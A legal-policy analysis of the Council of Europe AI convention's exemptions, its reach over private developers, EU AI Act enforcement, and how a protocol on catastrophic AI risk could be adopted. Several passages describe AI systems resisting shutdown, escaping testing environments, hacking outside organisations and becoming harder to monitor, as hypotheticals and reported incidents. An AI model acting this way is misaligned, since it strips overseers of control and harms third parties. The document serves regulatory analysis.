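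The committee's wording would have mattered for catastrophic risk. A government can easily show that an intelligence service's AI system is related to national security, but it would struggle to show that national security makes it necessary to skip a test of whether people can shut the system down.

### One dangerous model in four situations

Suppose a company's staff use its new, unreleased frontier model to write software and run its servers. They discover that the model disobeys its operators and resists attempts to shut it down. The company is based in a country that has joined the convention, which is in force.

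The convention probably applies, because the staff rely on the model for ordinary work, which is hard to describe as research on the model, and nobody is using it for security or defence. The government would have to address the risk, although Article 3(1)(b) lets it choose how to do so for private companies.

Suppose the company makes the same discovery while it is still training the model. Article 3(3) exempts this work unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights. A test on sealed computers would probably stay exempt, but a test that gives the model access to the internet might not. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described incidents in which agents acted against real systems and people during capability tests. The discovery also weakens the exemption, because a company that knows its model resists shutdown cannot easily maintain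 that further tests pose no danger to anyone. However, its government can act on the discovery only if it learns about it.

If an intelligence service uses the model to look for foreign spies, Article 3(2) lets the government decide whether the convention applies, though the service must still respect human rights law. Using the model to manage staff holidays has little to do with national security, so the convention should still cover that use. The exemption refers to a party's own security, so if a company supplies a foreign intelligence service, the company's government would have to explain how the work protects its own interests, which would not be difficult if the two countries are close allies.

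If the armed forces use the model to plan operations, the convention does not apply, even if the government wants it to. The government could adopt the same safeguards under its own law, but it would have no obligation to the other parties under the treaty.

| Where the model is | Main rule | Does the convention apply? | What could change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use by the company's staff | Article 3(3), research | Probably | A narrow reading of "made available for use" |
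| Still in training | Article 3(3), research | Generally not | Testing or similar work that could interfere with human rights |
| In use by an intelligence service | Article 3(2), security | Only if the government chooses | A purpose unrelated to national security |
| In use by the armed forces | Article 3(4), defence | No | A purpose unrelated to defence |

One model could easily be in all four situations. The company might be training a new version while its staff use the current one and two government agencies, one of them an intelligence service, run their own copies. If the intelligence service found the flaw first, it might classify the finding, and the convention would not require it to warn the company. The government would still have to address the risk from the civilian copies, but the officials responsible might not have the clearance to learn about the flaw.

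### Does internal use count as "made available"?

The convention does not define "made available for use". On a narrow reading, a developer makes a system available only by supplying it to someone else. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives this reading some support by listing "supply" and "making the systems available for use" as one lifecycle stage (paragraph 15). On a broader reading, the developer's own employees count as users. The same list places deployment and operation after the supply stage, and a company whose staff depend on a model every day has surely deployed it, so it would already have made the model available. This argument is not decisive, because the drafters noted that the stages need not happen in order.

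The drafting history complicates the broader reading. In the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, the research exemption ended if anyone tested a system "or otherwise used" it in ways that could interfere with human rights. Those words would have clearly covered risky internal use. The final text has "testing or similar activities" instead. A company could argue that the negotiators deliberately left out other uses. A government could reply that the negotiators no longer needed the words because they had limited the whole exemption to systems not yet available for use.

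EU law also leaves the question open. Stoyanova considers the AI Act a legitimate aid to interpreting the convention. The act counts supplying an AI system for the developer's "own use" as putting it into service, which favours the broader reading. But the act's preamble states that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

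A better argument is that Article 3(3) exempts only "research and development" activities, and a company that uses a model to run its servers is not doing research on it. This argument holds for most office work, but it fails if the company uses the model to help build a more capable successor, because that is research and development on a system that is not yet available. The company could claim the exemption for that work even if the current model is plainly in use. The government would then have to show that the work resembled testing and could interfere with human rights.

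The broader reading is still better because it fits the convention's aim of covering a system's whole lifecycle. But a government that did not want to regulate internal use could defend the narrow reading, and no court is responsible for correcting it.

The meaning of "made available" matters most for a model that a company decides not to release. If it means released to outsiders, the convention covers a model that a company considers safe and releases, while one it withholds as too dangerous can, perversely, stay exempt as research for as long as the danger lasts. The exception for risky testing reduces this problem, since a model that is hard to contain could well harm people outside the company. But applying the exception requires a judgment about the test, and the company will usually have most of the evidence.

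### What could a protocol bring back in?

Research would be the easiest to include. The Statute does not bar the Council of Europe from dealing with research, and the 2022 draft of the convention covered it. A protocol could apply to frontier models during training and internal use if it stated that Article 3(3) did not limit the protocol's duties. Universities might fear new burdens on ordinary research, which would be a good reason to write the protocol narrowly, but few of them could afford to train a frontier model.

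States could also waive the security exemption among themselves. Article 3(2) only frees a party from an obligation, so a group of governments could still accept that obligation in a protocol. One model is Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as updated in 2018, which Ævarsdóttir also mentions. It covers personal data that governments process for national security, but allows exceptions that are necessary and proportionate. It also requires independent and effective review of this processing under national law. A similar rule for AI could let a security-cleared national inspector examine an intelligence service's models without showing them to foreign governments.

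The Council of Europe's terrorism treaties show that it can deal with security. Its 2005 convention on preventing terrorism requires states to make recruitment and training for terrorism criminal offences. A 2015 protocol added offences such as travelling abroad for terrorism, and required each party to name a 24-hour contact point for exchanging information about people who do so. But these treaties mainly cover what states must punish, and governments have found it much easier to cooperate against terrorists than to accept rules for their own intelligence services.

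Defence raises a different problem, because Article 1(d) of the Statute excludes national defence from the scope of the Council of Europe itself. A few willing states cannot waive that limit in a protocol. Changing it would require an amendment to the Statute, ratified by two thirds of the member states, currently 31 of 46. The founders signed the Statute in May 1949, a month after the North Atlantic Treaty created NATO. Two of the ten, Ireland and Sweden, stayed out of the alliance, and giving the new organisation a role in defence would have been difficult without reopening that division.

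The scope of Article 1(d) is less clear. The 2005 terrorism convention fits a strict reading, since it excludes the activities of armed forces in an armed conflict and most official military duties, where other international law governs them. But UN terrorism treaties contain similar clauses, and the UN has no equivalent of Article 1(d), so the convention's exclusion is weak evidence of what the Statute requires.

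The organisation's work on Ukraine suggests that Article 1(d) sets a narrower limit. In 2023, it set up a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion. In December 2025, states signed a Council of Europe convention to create a commission that will decide compensation claims. The claims can concern missile strikes on homes and other direct results of military action, so Article 1(d) cannot exclude everything connected with war. However, the commission deals with harm after it has happened and does not tell any state how to equip its forces or defend its territory.

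As Ævarsdóttir notes, military activities can fall under the European Convention on Human Rights, and a 2002 protocol to that convention abolished the death penalty even in wartime. Convention 108+ also covers data processing for both defence and security, with exceptions. The Council of Europe has therefore adopted binding rules that affect armed forces, and the AI negotiators could probably have done the same. The Statute did not force them to exclude defence as completely as they did.

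A protocol that limited which AI systems an army could deploy would look much more like a weapons treaty than a data protection rule. Governments that opposed it would have a strong argument against it under Article 1(d). Ævarsdóttir recalls that when PACE called for regulation of lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, it named the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the appropriate place to negotiate.

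A safer approach would be to regulate general-purpose models before they reach the armed forces. A developer that sells to both civilian and military customers probably does most of a model's training before adapting it for either. A protocol could require safety tests at that stage, which would also benefit the armed forces. This requirement would not cover the later military version, or a model that a defence ministry trained itself.

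## Would it bind the companies that build frontier models?

The convention binds governments, not companies. Each government chooses how far to apply the rules to the private sector and may rely on voluntary measures. The EU has chosen to apply them through its AI Act, which places binding duties on frontier developers, but other countries do not take on those duties by joining the convention. A protocol could require every party to impose similar duties, but the United States, home to many of these developers, agreed to the convention only because it let each government decide how far to apply the rules to companies.

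### What must governments do about private companies?

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this includes companies that provide public services under contract (paragraph 28). If a health ministry hires a frontier developer to run a service that advises patients, the convention covers that service. It probably does not cover the training of the underlying model, which the developer built for all its customers.

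Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private activity, which includes nearly everything a frontier developer does. Each party "shall address risks and impacts" from this activity in a way that fits the convention's aim. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time, and the article does not bar it from switching to the second, looser option.

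Paragraph 29 of the explanatory report says that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. A government must have measures in place, but these can be "administrative and voluntary" and do not necessarily require new legislation. It could therefore rely on a code of conduct that developers are free to leave. A government would find it hard to defend a code that no developer had signed, but a widely signed code with weak commitments might be enough. Paragraph 30 says that governments that do not apply the chapters are expected to develop their approaches over time, but it sets no deadline.

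Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options, which is unsurprising because the chapters leave governments so much latitude. For frontier AI, the difference is clearest in Article 16. A government that applies the chapters must extend that article's rules on monitoring, documentation and testing to private developers, while one that takes other measures does not have to. Under either option, a government keeps its existing human rights obligations, including any duty to protect life from dangerous AI.

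### How did this compromise come about?

Stoyanova's comparison of the published texts shows that the first two drafts applied directly to public and private actors, including companies, and defined an "AI provider", an "AI user" and an "AI subject". An AI subject was a person affected by a system, and had specific rights, such as access to relevant records. The July 2023 draft dropped the three definitions and the direct coverage of companies. Hoxtell notes that private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings then fell considerably, which suggests that companies saw little left to worry about.

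The drafts do not show who wanted the change. Hoxtell interviewed people involved in the talks and found that the United States had made clear from the beginning that it would accept binding rules on public bodies and their contractors, but not on the rest of the private sector. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so the United States had little domestic law for its negotiators to rely on. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the American position.

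The European Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default and to let governments exempt them. The United States wanted it to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. In January 2024 the talks stalled. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

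Hoxtell concludes that the American model prevailed, although the Commission won the requirement that each party declare its choice. That is right about Chapters II to VI, but the final text goes a little further than the American model because a government that declines to apply those chapters must still address risks from private actors. The EU could concede because its AI Act would regulate companies in its own market regardless, and because several member states, including Germany and France, cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text.

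PACE called the result "a significant loophole" and urged Council of Europe members to apply the convention fully to private actors. The five countries that had threatened to stay out without this concession all signed, but none has ratified, so the convention does not yet legally bind them.

### What have governments declared?

The Dutch government's treaty database lists declarations on private actors from only Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make one, so the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan have not yet said what they would do about private actors.

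Norway's declaration is the simplest and broadest. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without qualification. Article 3 asks each party to specify how it intends to meet the obligation, but Ukraine's declaration does little more than repeat the article's wording. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any, so other governments could not tell from the declaration whether a Ukrainian developer would face a law, a voluntary code or something else.

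The EU will apply the same chapters as Norway, but through the AI Act and possibly other EU law. Its declaration refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, wording that already appeared in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). This wording does not mention development, so a company that trained a model in Europe but neither released nor used it there would seem to fall outside the declaration. Norway's declaration does not have this gap.

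### What does the AI Act require of frontier developers?

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

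Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building such a model. Under Article 55, they must also evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. These duties are much more specific than the convention's, and they apply to the company itself.

The act's articles do not name loss of control, but the accompanying code of practice does. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

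Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To assess loss of control, a developer would study how it could happen, test the model for relevant abilities and tendencies (such as deception or self-replication), and compare the results with limits it had set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should reduce it before going ahead.

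The code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for these judgments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles they must assign, covering oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance. These rules are sensible, but each company still proposes its own limits for acceptable risk, so two developers could follow the same procedure and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

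### How is enforcement going?

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems that year but left these powers intact.

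Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily provided documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

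In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the replies by early December and could open formal investigations that month.

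Whether the act covers these incidents is disputed. According to Constantin, lawyers say that the act's research exemption excludes testing. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials better than an agent's unplanned escape. The convention's research exemption has a wider exception for risky testing, so the convention might cover an escape that the act does not. If the lawyers are right, the EU would need to rely on other laws, such as those against hacking.

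The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Staffing is another concern, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

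### Why don't other parties take on the same duties?

The AI Act is the EU's way of carrying out the convention, and joining the convention does not commit other countries to the act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) provides for the EU to implement the convention "exclusively" through the act and other EU law. Article 27(2) of the convention lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves, and includes other countries only to the extent that those rules already bind them, for example through the single market. Japan could therefore ratify the convention without adopting any rule on systemic risk.

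The act applies to foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic only because they offer models in the EU. They would have to respond to the AI Office even if the United States had never signed the convention. A developer that kept a model out of the European market could largely avoid the act.

The convention also does not prevent the EU from weakening its own rules. If the EU repealed the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, it could argue that the rest of the act still satisfied the convention, which does not mention such models.

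### Could a protocol remove the choice?

A protocol could require each party to impose legal duties on frontier developers, with no option to rely on voluntary measures. Its drafters would need to say so expressly, because Council of Europe protocols often treat their provisions as additional articles of the main treaty and apply the rest of that treaty to them. If a protocol on catastrophic risk used this formula without an exception, a government could argue that the choice in Article 3(1)(b) still applied.

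The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime is a precedent for duties concerning companies. It requires parties to ensure that companies can be held liable for certain offences committed for their benefit. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK have all joined it, so despite their objection to the AI convention, they do not reject every treaty that requires them to regulate companies. But punishing companies for hacking is much less controversial than telling them how to develop their main product. The American negotiators' problem would also return unless Congress had passed a suitable law.

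A protocol would add least in the EU, where the AI Act already contains many of the likely duties, although it would make those duties harder to repeal. It would add more in countries such as the UK, Japan and Canada, because of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU required model evaluations.

If the United States stayed out, the parties could still bar companies from selling models in their markets that had not passed the required tests. The EU influences American developers this way now, and a larger group of countries would have more bargaining power. But a sales ban would not help with a dangerous model that an American company used only internally in the United States.

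### What would the federal clause change?

In a federation, the federal government may lack the power to carry out everything in a treaty. Article 33 of the convention therefore lets a federation accept obligations in a way that fits its division of powers, as long as the convention applies to the federal government. If a matter falls to its states or provinces, the federal government must send them the relevant provisions with a "favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, but it does not have to make them comply.

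This is the only reservation the convention allows, and a country must make it when it signs or ratifies. The United States and Canada have not recorded one but still could. According to the Council of Europe, any resulting differences in coverage must rest on the country's constitution or other fundamental principles about the division of powers (paragraph 163), so a political decision to leave AI to the states would not be enough.

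The federal clause should make little difference to how the United States regulates frontier AI. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which surely includes models that companies sell nationwide. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order states to pass or enforce laws, but a federal agency could supervise developers directly. California has its own frontier law because Congress has left room for one, not because the Constitution reserves the subject to California. The choice in Article 3(1)(b) therefore gives the United States far more freedom than the federal clause does.

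Canada would have a stronger case for using the clause. In the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, its highest court of appeal at the time held that joining a treaty does not give the federal parliament power over provincial matters, which include much of business and contract law. But in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions, partly because one province's failure to act could harm the others. The same is true of catastrophic AI risk, so the federal government could probably regulate frontier developers, though the provinces might challenge it.

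A protocol could include a narrower federal clause that lets a country choose which level of government regulates developers but requires that at least one does. The United States could then rely on California's law for companies there, if that law met the protocol's standards, and the federal government would regulate developers in states without such a law.

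## How could a protocol be adopted, and how have earlier ones fared?

Governments could add rules on catastrophic risk to the convention by amending it or by adopting a protocol. An amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it, so a protocol is the more realistic choice. The Committee of Ministers can adopt one by a two-thirds majority, even before the convention enters into force. Earlier Council of Europe protocols suggest that drafting can take a few months if governments already agree on the substance. Ratification is much slower. Two of the four closest precedents are still not in force, one of them eight years after it opened for signature.

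### Why not amend the convention?

Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe convention, any party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference of the parties can propose an amendment. If the proposal comes from a party or the Committee, the conference gives its opinion. The Committee then decides whether to approve the amendment. Article 28 does not specify a majority for this decision, so the Committee's usual two-thirds rule should apply. An approved amendment goes to the parties and takes effect on the thirtieth day after all of them have accepted it.

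That last step gives every party a veto. If the convention had 20 parties and 19 accepted an amendment requiring safety tests for frontier models, the amendment would bind nobody until the twentieth accepted it too. That government could block the amendment without refusing it, by leaving the matter with its parliament.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters chose this rule to give all parties an equal say and keep the convention uniform as it develops (paragraph 153). But they intended Article 28 mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and expected governments to make major ones through amending protocols (paragraph 149).

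An amending protocol changes the text of the convention it amends and sets its own conditions for entry into force, while an additional protocol leaves that text unchanged. An additional protocol suits catastrophic risk better, because governments can agree on stricter rules for frontier models without renegotiating what the convention says about welfare software or asylum decisions. An amending protocol would make sense mainly if governments wanted to remove an exclusion, such as the one for research, for every party.

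### Where does the power to adopt a protocol come from?

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine has an article providing for protocols. The AI convention has no such article, but this matters less than it might seem.

The preamble allows for further instruments, and its wording became broader during the negotiations. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reproduces an earlier draft that referred to "binding or non-binding instruments" on the application of AI "in specific sectors". The negotiators changed "specific sectors" to "specific issues", which removed the limit to sectors. They also dropped "binding or non-binding", but "instruments" on its own normally includes both.

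Article 23(2)(b) requires the parties to consult on "the possible supplementation to or amendment of this Convention". Listing the two separately implies that governments can add to the convention without amending it. The 2001 cybercrime convention contains nearly the same phrase and also has no article on protocols, and governments have since adopted two protocols to it.

The power to adopt a protocol comes from the Statute of the Council of Europe, not from the Convention's preamble or Article 23. Under Article 15(a) of the Statute, in the English text published by Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, Hungary's database of legislation, the Committee of Ministers must consider what action would further the organisation's aim, including "the conclusion of conventions or agreements". The Council of Europe's Treaty Office cites the same article as the basis for its multilateral treaties. Governments have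 used this power for treaties on farm animals, match-fixing and safety at football grounds, so a protocol on AI disasters would fall well within it, as long as the protocol did not cover national defence.

### What are the steps, and who votes?

A protocol would normally go through six stages:

1. Someone proposes it. The Committee of Ministers can act on its own initiative or on a recommendation from PACE. The Assembly's June 2026 text on super AI was a resolution, which states the Assembly's own position. To ask the Committee for a protocol, PACE would normally adopt a recommendation.
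2. The Committee gives a group of government experts a mandate and a deadline.
3. The experts negotiate the text and write a commentary on it. For the closing articles, they can start from the Council of Europe's *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d'amendement* (2017), a set of standard clauses.
4. PACE gives its opinion on the draft.
5. The Committee adopts the protocol and opens it for signature.
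6. States sign and ratify, and the protocol enters into force once enough of them have done so.

Under a 1993 Council of Europe resolution, opening a treaty for signature requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit on the Committee of Ministers. Adopting the text requires the same majority. With 46 member states, a protocol needs at least 24 votes in favour, and it could pass with 24 for, 12 against and 10 abstentions. If every government voted for or against, it would need 31, so the 27 EU countries would need four more votes.

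No single member can therefore block a protocol. In practice the Committee looks for consensus, and it would gain little by outvoting the UK or France on a treaty that depended on them to regulate developers. The United States, Canada and Japan are not members and have no vote at this stage, so they could influence the text only while the experts were drafting it.

### Could drafting begin before the convention is in force?

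Drafting could begin now because the Committee's power comes from the Statute, not the AI convention. An amendment would have to wait, since Article 28 depends on parties and a conference that do not exist yet. The convention has two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, one from the EU and one from Bosnia and Herzegovina, which ratified it on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

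The biomedicine convention provides a precedent, since its protocol against human cloning opened for signature in January 1998, almost two years before the convention itself entered into force. Article 4 of that protocol, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), requires a state to ratify the convention before the protocol or at the same time. If an AI protocol used this rule, a government could send both treaties to its parliament together.

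Some governments would object that the Council of Europe should bring its first AI treaty into force before starting a second. The objection is reasonable as far as workload goes, since the same officials would probably handle both. But waiting would delay a protocol for reasons unrelated to frontier AI.

CDNET, the committee currently responsible for the convention, is the obvious body to draft a protocol, but the Committee of Ministers would have to add that task to its mandate. The ministers could instead create a temporary committee, as they did for foreign terrorist fighters in 2015. This seems the better choice because the work would need people who have tested frontier models, and the new committee's mandate could invite the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention.

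### When may a protocol depart from the convention?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules. Many of them reflect customary law, so they also matter to countries that never joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States and France.

Article 41 allows some of the parties to a treaty to modify it among themselves, as long as the treaty does not prohibit this. The change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The states concerned must notify the other parties of the planned change.

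A protocol with stricter safety rules should be easy to defend. For example, if Norway and Japan agreed to require tests before a company used a frontier model internally, Canada would lose none of its rights under the convention. The tests would also serve the convention's purpose by protecting people's lives. A protocol that let governments suspend people's right to a remedy during an AI emergency would be much harder to defend.

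Stricter rules probably do not count as a departure from the AI convention, because Article 22 lets any party give wider protection. The explanatory report applies this to "existing and future binding international instruments" that add to the convention's protection (paragraph 127), which would include a protocol on catastrophic risk.

Suppose Norway and Japan ratified both the convention and a protocol, while Canada ratified only the convention. Norway and Japan would owe each other the duties in both treaties, but would owe Canada only those in the convention. If the treaties conflicted, the protocol, as the later one, would generally prevail between Norway and Japan. The drafters should still expressly override any of the convention's exclusions that they do not want to apply to the protocol.

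### Protocols that governments adopted quickly

The four closest precedents differ widely in speed and uptake. The table shows their status at the end of November 2026.

| Protocol | What prompted it | Drafting time | Ratifications required | Entry into force | Ratifications so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning (1998) | The cloning of Dolly the sheep | Under 9 months | 5 states, including 4 members | 1 March 2001 | 24 |
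| Foreign terrorist fighters (2015) | A UN Security Council resolution | About 4 months | 6, including 4 members | 1 July 2017 | 33, including the EU |
| Data protection (2018) | New technology and EU reform | About 7 years | All parties to the 1981 convention or, since October 2023, 38 | Not in force | 34 |
| Electronic evidence (2022) | Evidence stored abroad | About 4 years | 5 parties to the cybercrime convention | Not in force | 4 |

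In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. By the autumn, the legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had a draft protocol against cloning people before it (PACE, *Draft additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, 1997). The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol that November.

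The cloning protocol prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Nobody had cloned a person at the time, and the preamble says only that this "may become a technical possibility". The Council of Europe has therefore used a protocol to ban something before anyone had done it. Governments that object to writing rules for AI disasters that have not happened would have to explain why AI should be treated differently from cloning.

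The cloning ban was easy to agree on partly because it left out the difficult questions. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) treats the cloning of cells as acceptable and leaves the use of embryonic cells to a later protocol on embryos, which governments never adopted. Each country was also left to define "human being" in its own law, and the Netherlands declared when it signed that the term meant only people who had been born. An AI protocol that left the definition of "loss of control" to national law would have very little effect.

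Uptake has been moderate. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* lists 24 ratifications and nine countries that signed but did not ratify, including France, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Germany and the UK never signed. Several countries with a lot of biomedical research are therefore outside the protocol, though they may still ban human cloning. France, for example, made it a serious crime in 2004. No one is known to have cloned a person, but the protocol only partly explains this, because many countries outside it have their own bans and the procedure would be very dangerous for the child.

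The Council of Europe adopted its protocol on foreign terrorist fighters even faster. In September 2014, as thousands of people travelled to join Islamic State, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise travel for terrorism. The Council of Europe set up a drafting committee in January 2015, the month of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol that May.

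Even then, it took nearly two years from adoption to get six ratifications. They came from Albania, Monaco, Denmark, Italy, Moldova, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Council of Europe Convention*. Belgium signed on the first day and suffered a major terrorist attack five months later, but did not ratify until 2023. The UK, Spain and Poland also signed that day and still have not ratified. A government that doesn't oppose a treaty may still delay ratifying it, often because its existing law already covers most of what the treaty requires and parliament always has more urgent business.

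### Protocols that stalled

Police investigating a crime often need data that a company stores in another country, and a formal request to that country's government can take months. Parties to the cybercrime convention had been looking for a solution since 2012, according to ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia of internet governance. They negotiated the electronic evidence protocol from 2017 to 2021. Among other things, it lets authorities in one country request a subscriber's details directly from a company in another.

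The Council of Europe lists 52 signatories to its *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* but only four ratifications, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. The United States, the UK, France and Germany have signed but not ratified it. The EU and the Council of Europe run a joint project to help EU countries apply the protocol, and 150 Italian judges and prosecutors attended its training in autumn 2026. Hungary is the only EU country that has ratified the protocol.

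The ratifying states have also attached conditions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, Japan reserved the right not to apply the article on direct requests to companies for subscriber details, one of the protocol's main innovations. Hungary and Costa Rica require a prosecutor, judge or other independent authority to supervise such requests, and want to be notified of each one at the same time as the company.

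These conditions may explain why ratification is slow. A government has to change its rules on criminal procedure and decide how far it will let foreign police deal with companies on its territory. EU countries have also had to prepare for the EU's own law on electronic evidence. An AI protocol would face similar problems. Most countries would need new legislation before they could inspect or restrict a frontier model, and EU governments might see little urgency in ratifying a treaty that largely repeated the AI Act.

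The data protection protocol stalled for a different reason, which was that every party to the 1981 data protection convention initially had to ratify it before it could take effect. The protocol amends that convention to create Convention 108+. Work began around 2011, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2018. The drafters had foreseen that full ratification might fail, so they allowed the protocol to enter into force after five years with only 38 ratifications, among the states that had ratified it.

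That fallback proved essential because Russia, which is still a party to the 1981 convention despite being expelled from the Council of Europe in 2022, could otherwise have blocked the update on its own. But the lower threshold of 38 ratifications is still high, and the protocol has not reached it. Digital Policy Alert (2023) counted 25 ratifications in June 2023, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* now lists 34. Eleven countries ratified in 2023, but only three have done so since, most recently Moldova in May 2026. At the rate since 2023, the protocol would enter into force in about 2030.

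Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway got around the delay by declaring that they would apply the protocol provisionally, and Norway has done so since February 2019 without ratifying. An AI protocol could include the same option, letting willing governments exchange warnings about dangerous models before it entered into force. Provisional application would help less with duties on companies, because most governments cannot impose those without a new law.

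The Council of Europe has continued to adopt protocols despite slow ratification. *Council of Europe Adopts Protocol Amending the Convention* (Plachta, 2025) reports that it adopted another change to its terrorism convention in July 2025. That change did not open for signature until May 2026. *Council of Europe Adopts Additional Protocol to the Criminal Asset Recovery Convention* (Plachta, 2026) reports that it also adopted a protocol on criminal assets in May 2026. The UK and the EU were among that protocol's first nine signatories in October.

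### The ozone treaties

The standard example of a successful protocol to a framework convention is the Montreal Protocol, which was negotiated outside the Council of Europe. Governments agreed its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in March 1985. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force, and initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. It entered into force in January 1989, and every UN member state has since joined both treaties. Several features of the protocol helped. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries to comply. The parties could also tighten limits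 on chemicals already covered by the protocol if two-thirds of them voted to do so, and the new limits bound every party without further ratification. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and that the largest, DuPont, came to support controls as it developed substitutes.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Drafting speed seems to depend mostly on how much governments still have to decide. In 1997, hardly any government wanted to defend cloning people, and by 2015 the Security Council had already decided which conduct states must punish. On frontier AI, however, governments disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and no international body has ordered them to prevent one. Talks on a protocol would probably be more like those on electronic evidence, which also affected large American technology companies.

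If a committee started work in January 2027 and matched the pace of the 2015 protocol, an AI protocol would enter into force around mid-2029. At the pace of the electronic evidence protocol, it would still not be in force in 2036. In both cases, the convention itself would also have to be in force by then. A serious AI incident might speed up drafting, as Dolly and the terrorist attacks did for earlier protocols, but Belgium's eight-year delay suggests that it would speed up ratification less.

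Supporters of a ban on some kinds of AI can reasonably cite the cloning protocol, but human cloning was easier to ban. Governments gave up little because no industry depended on cloning people, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on frontier models. The prohibited act was also easy to recognise. A laboratory can check whether a child has the same nuclear genes as someone else, but no comparable test can show whether a model will escape human control. And a scientist can clone cells for research without trying to create a person, while the training that makes a model useful may also make it dangerous.

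A narrow prohibition would therefore resemble the cloning ban much more than a moratorium on super AI would. Governments could, for example, ban companies from deliberately releasing a model that had copied itself and resisted shutdown in tests. Few companies would openly defend doing that. But as with cloning, governments might pass the narrow ban and leave the harder question of which models companies may build to a later protocol that never comes.

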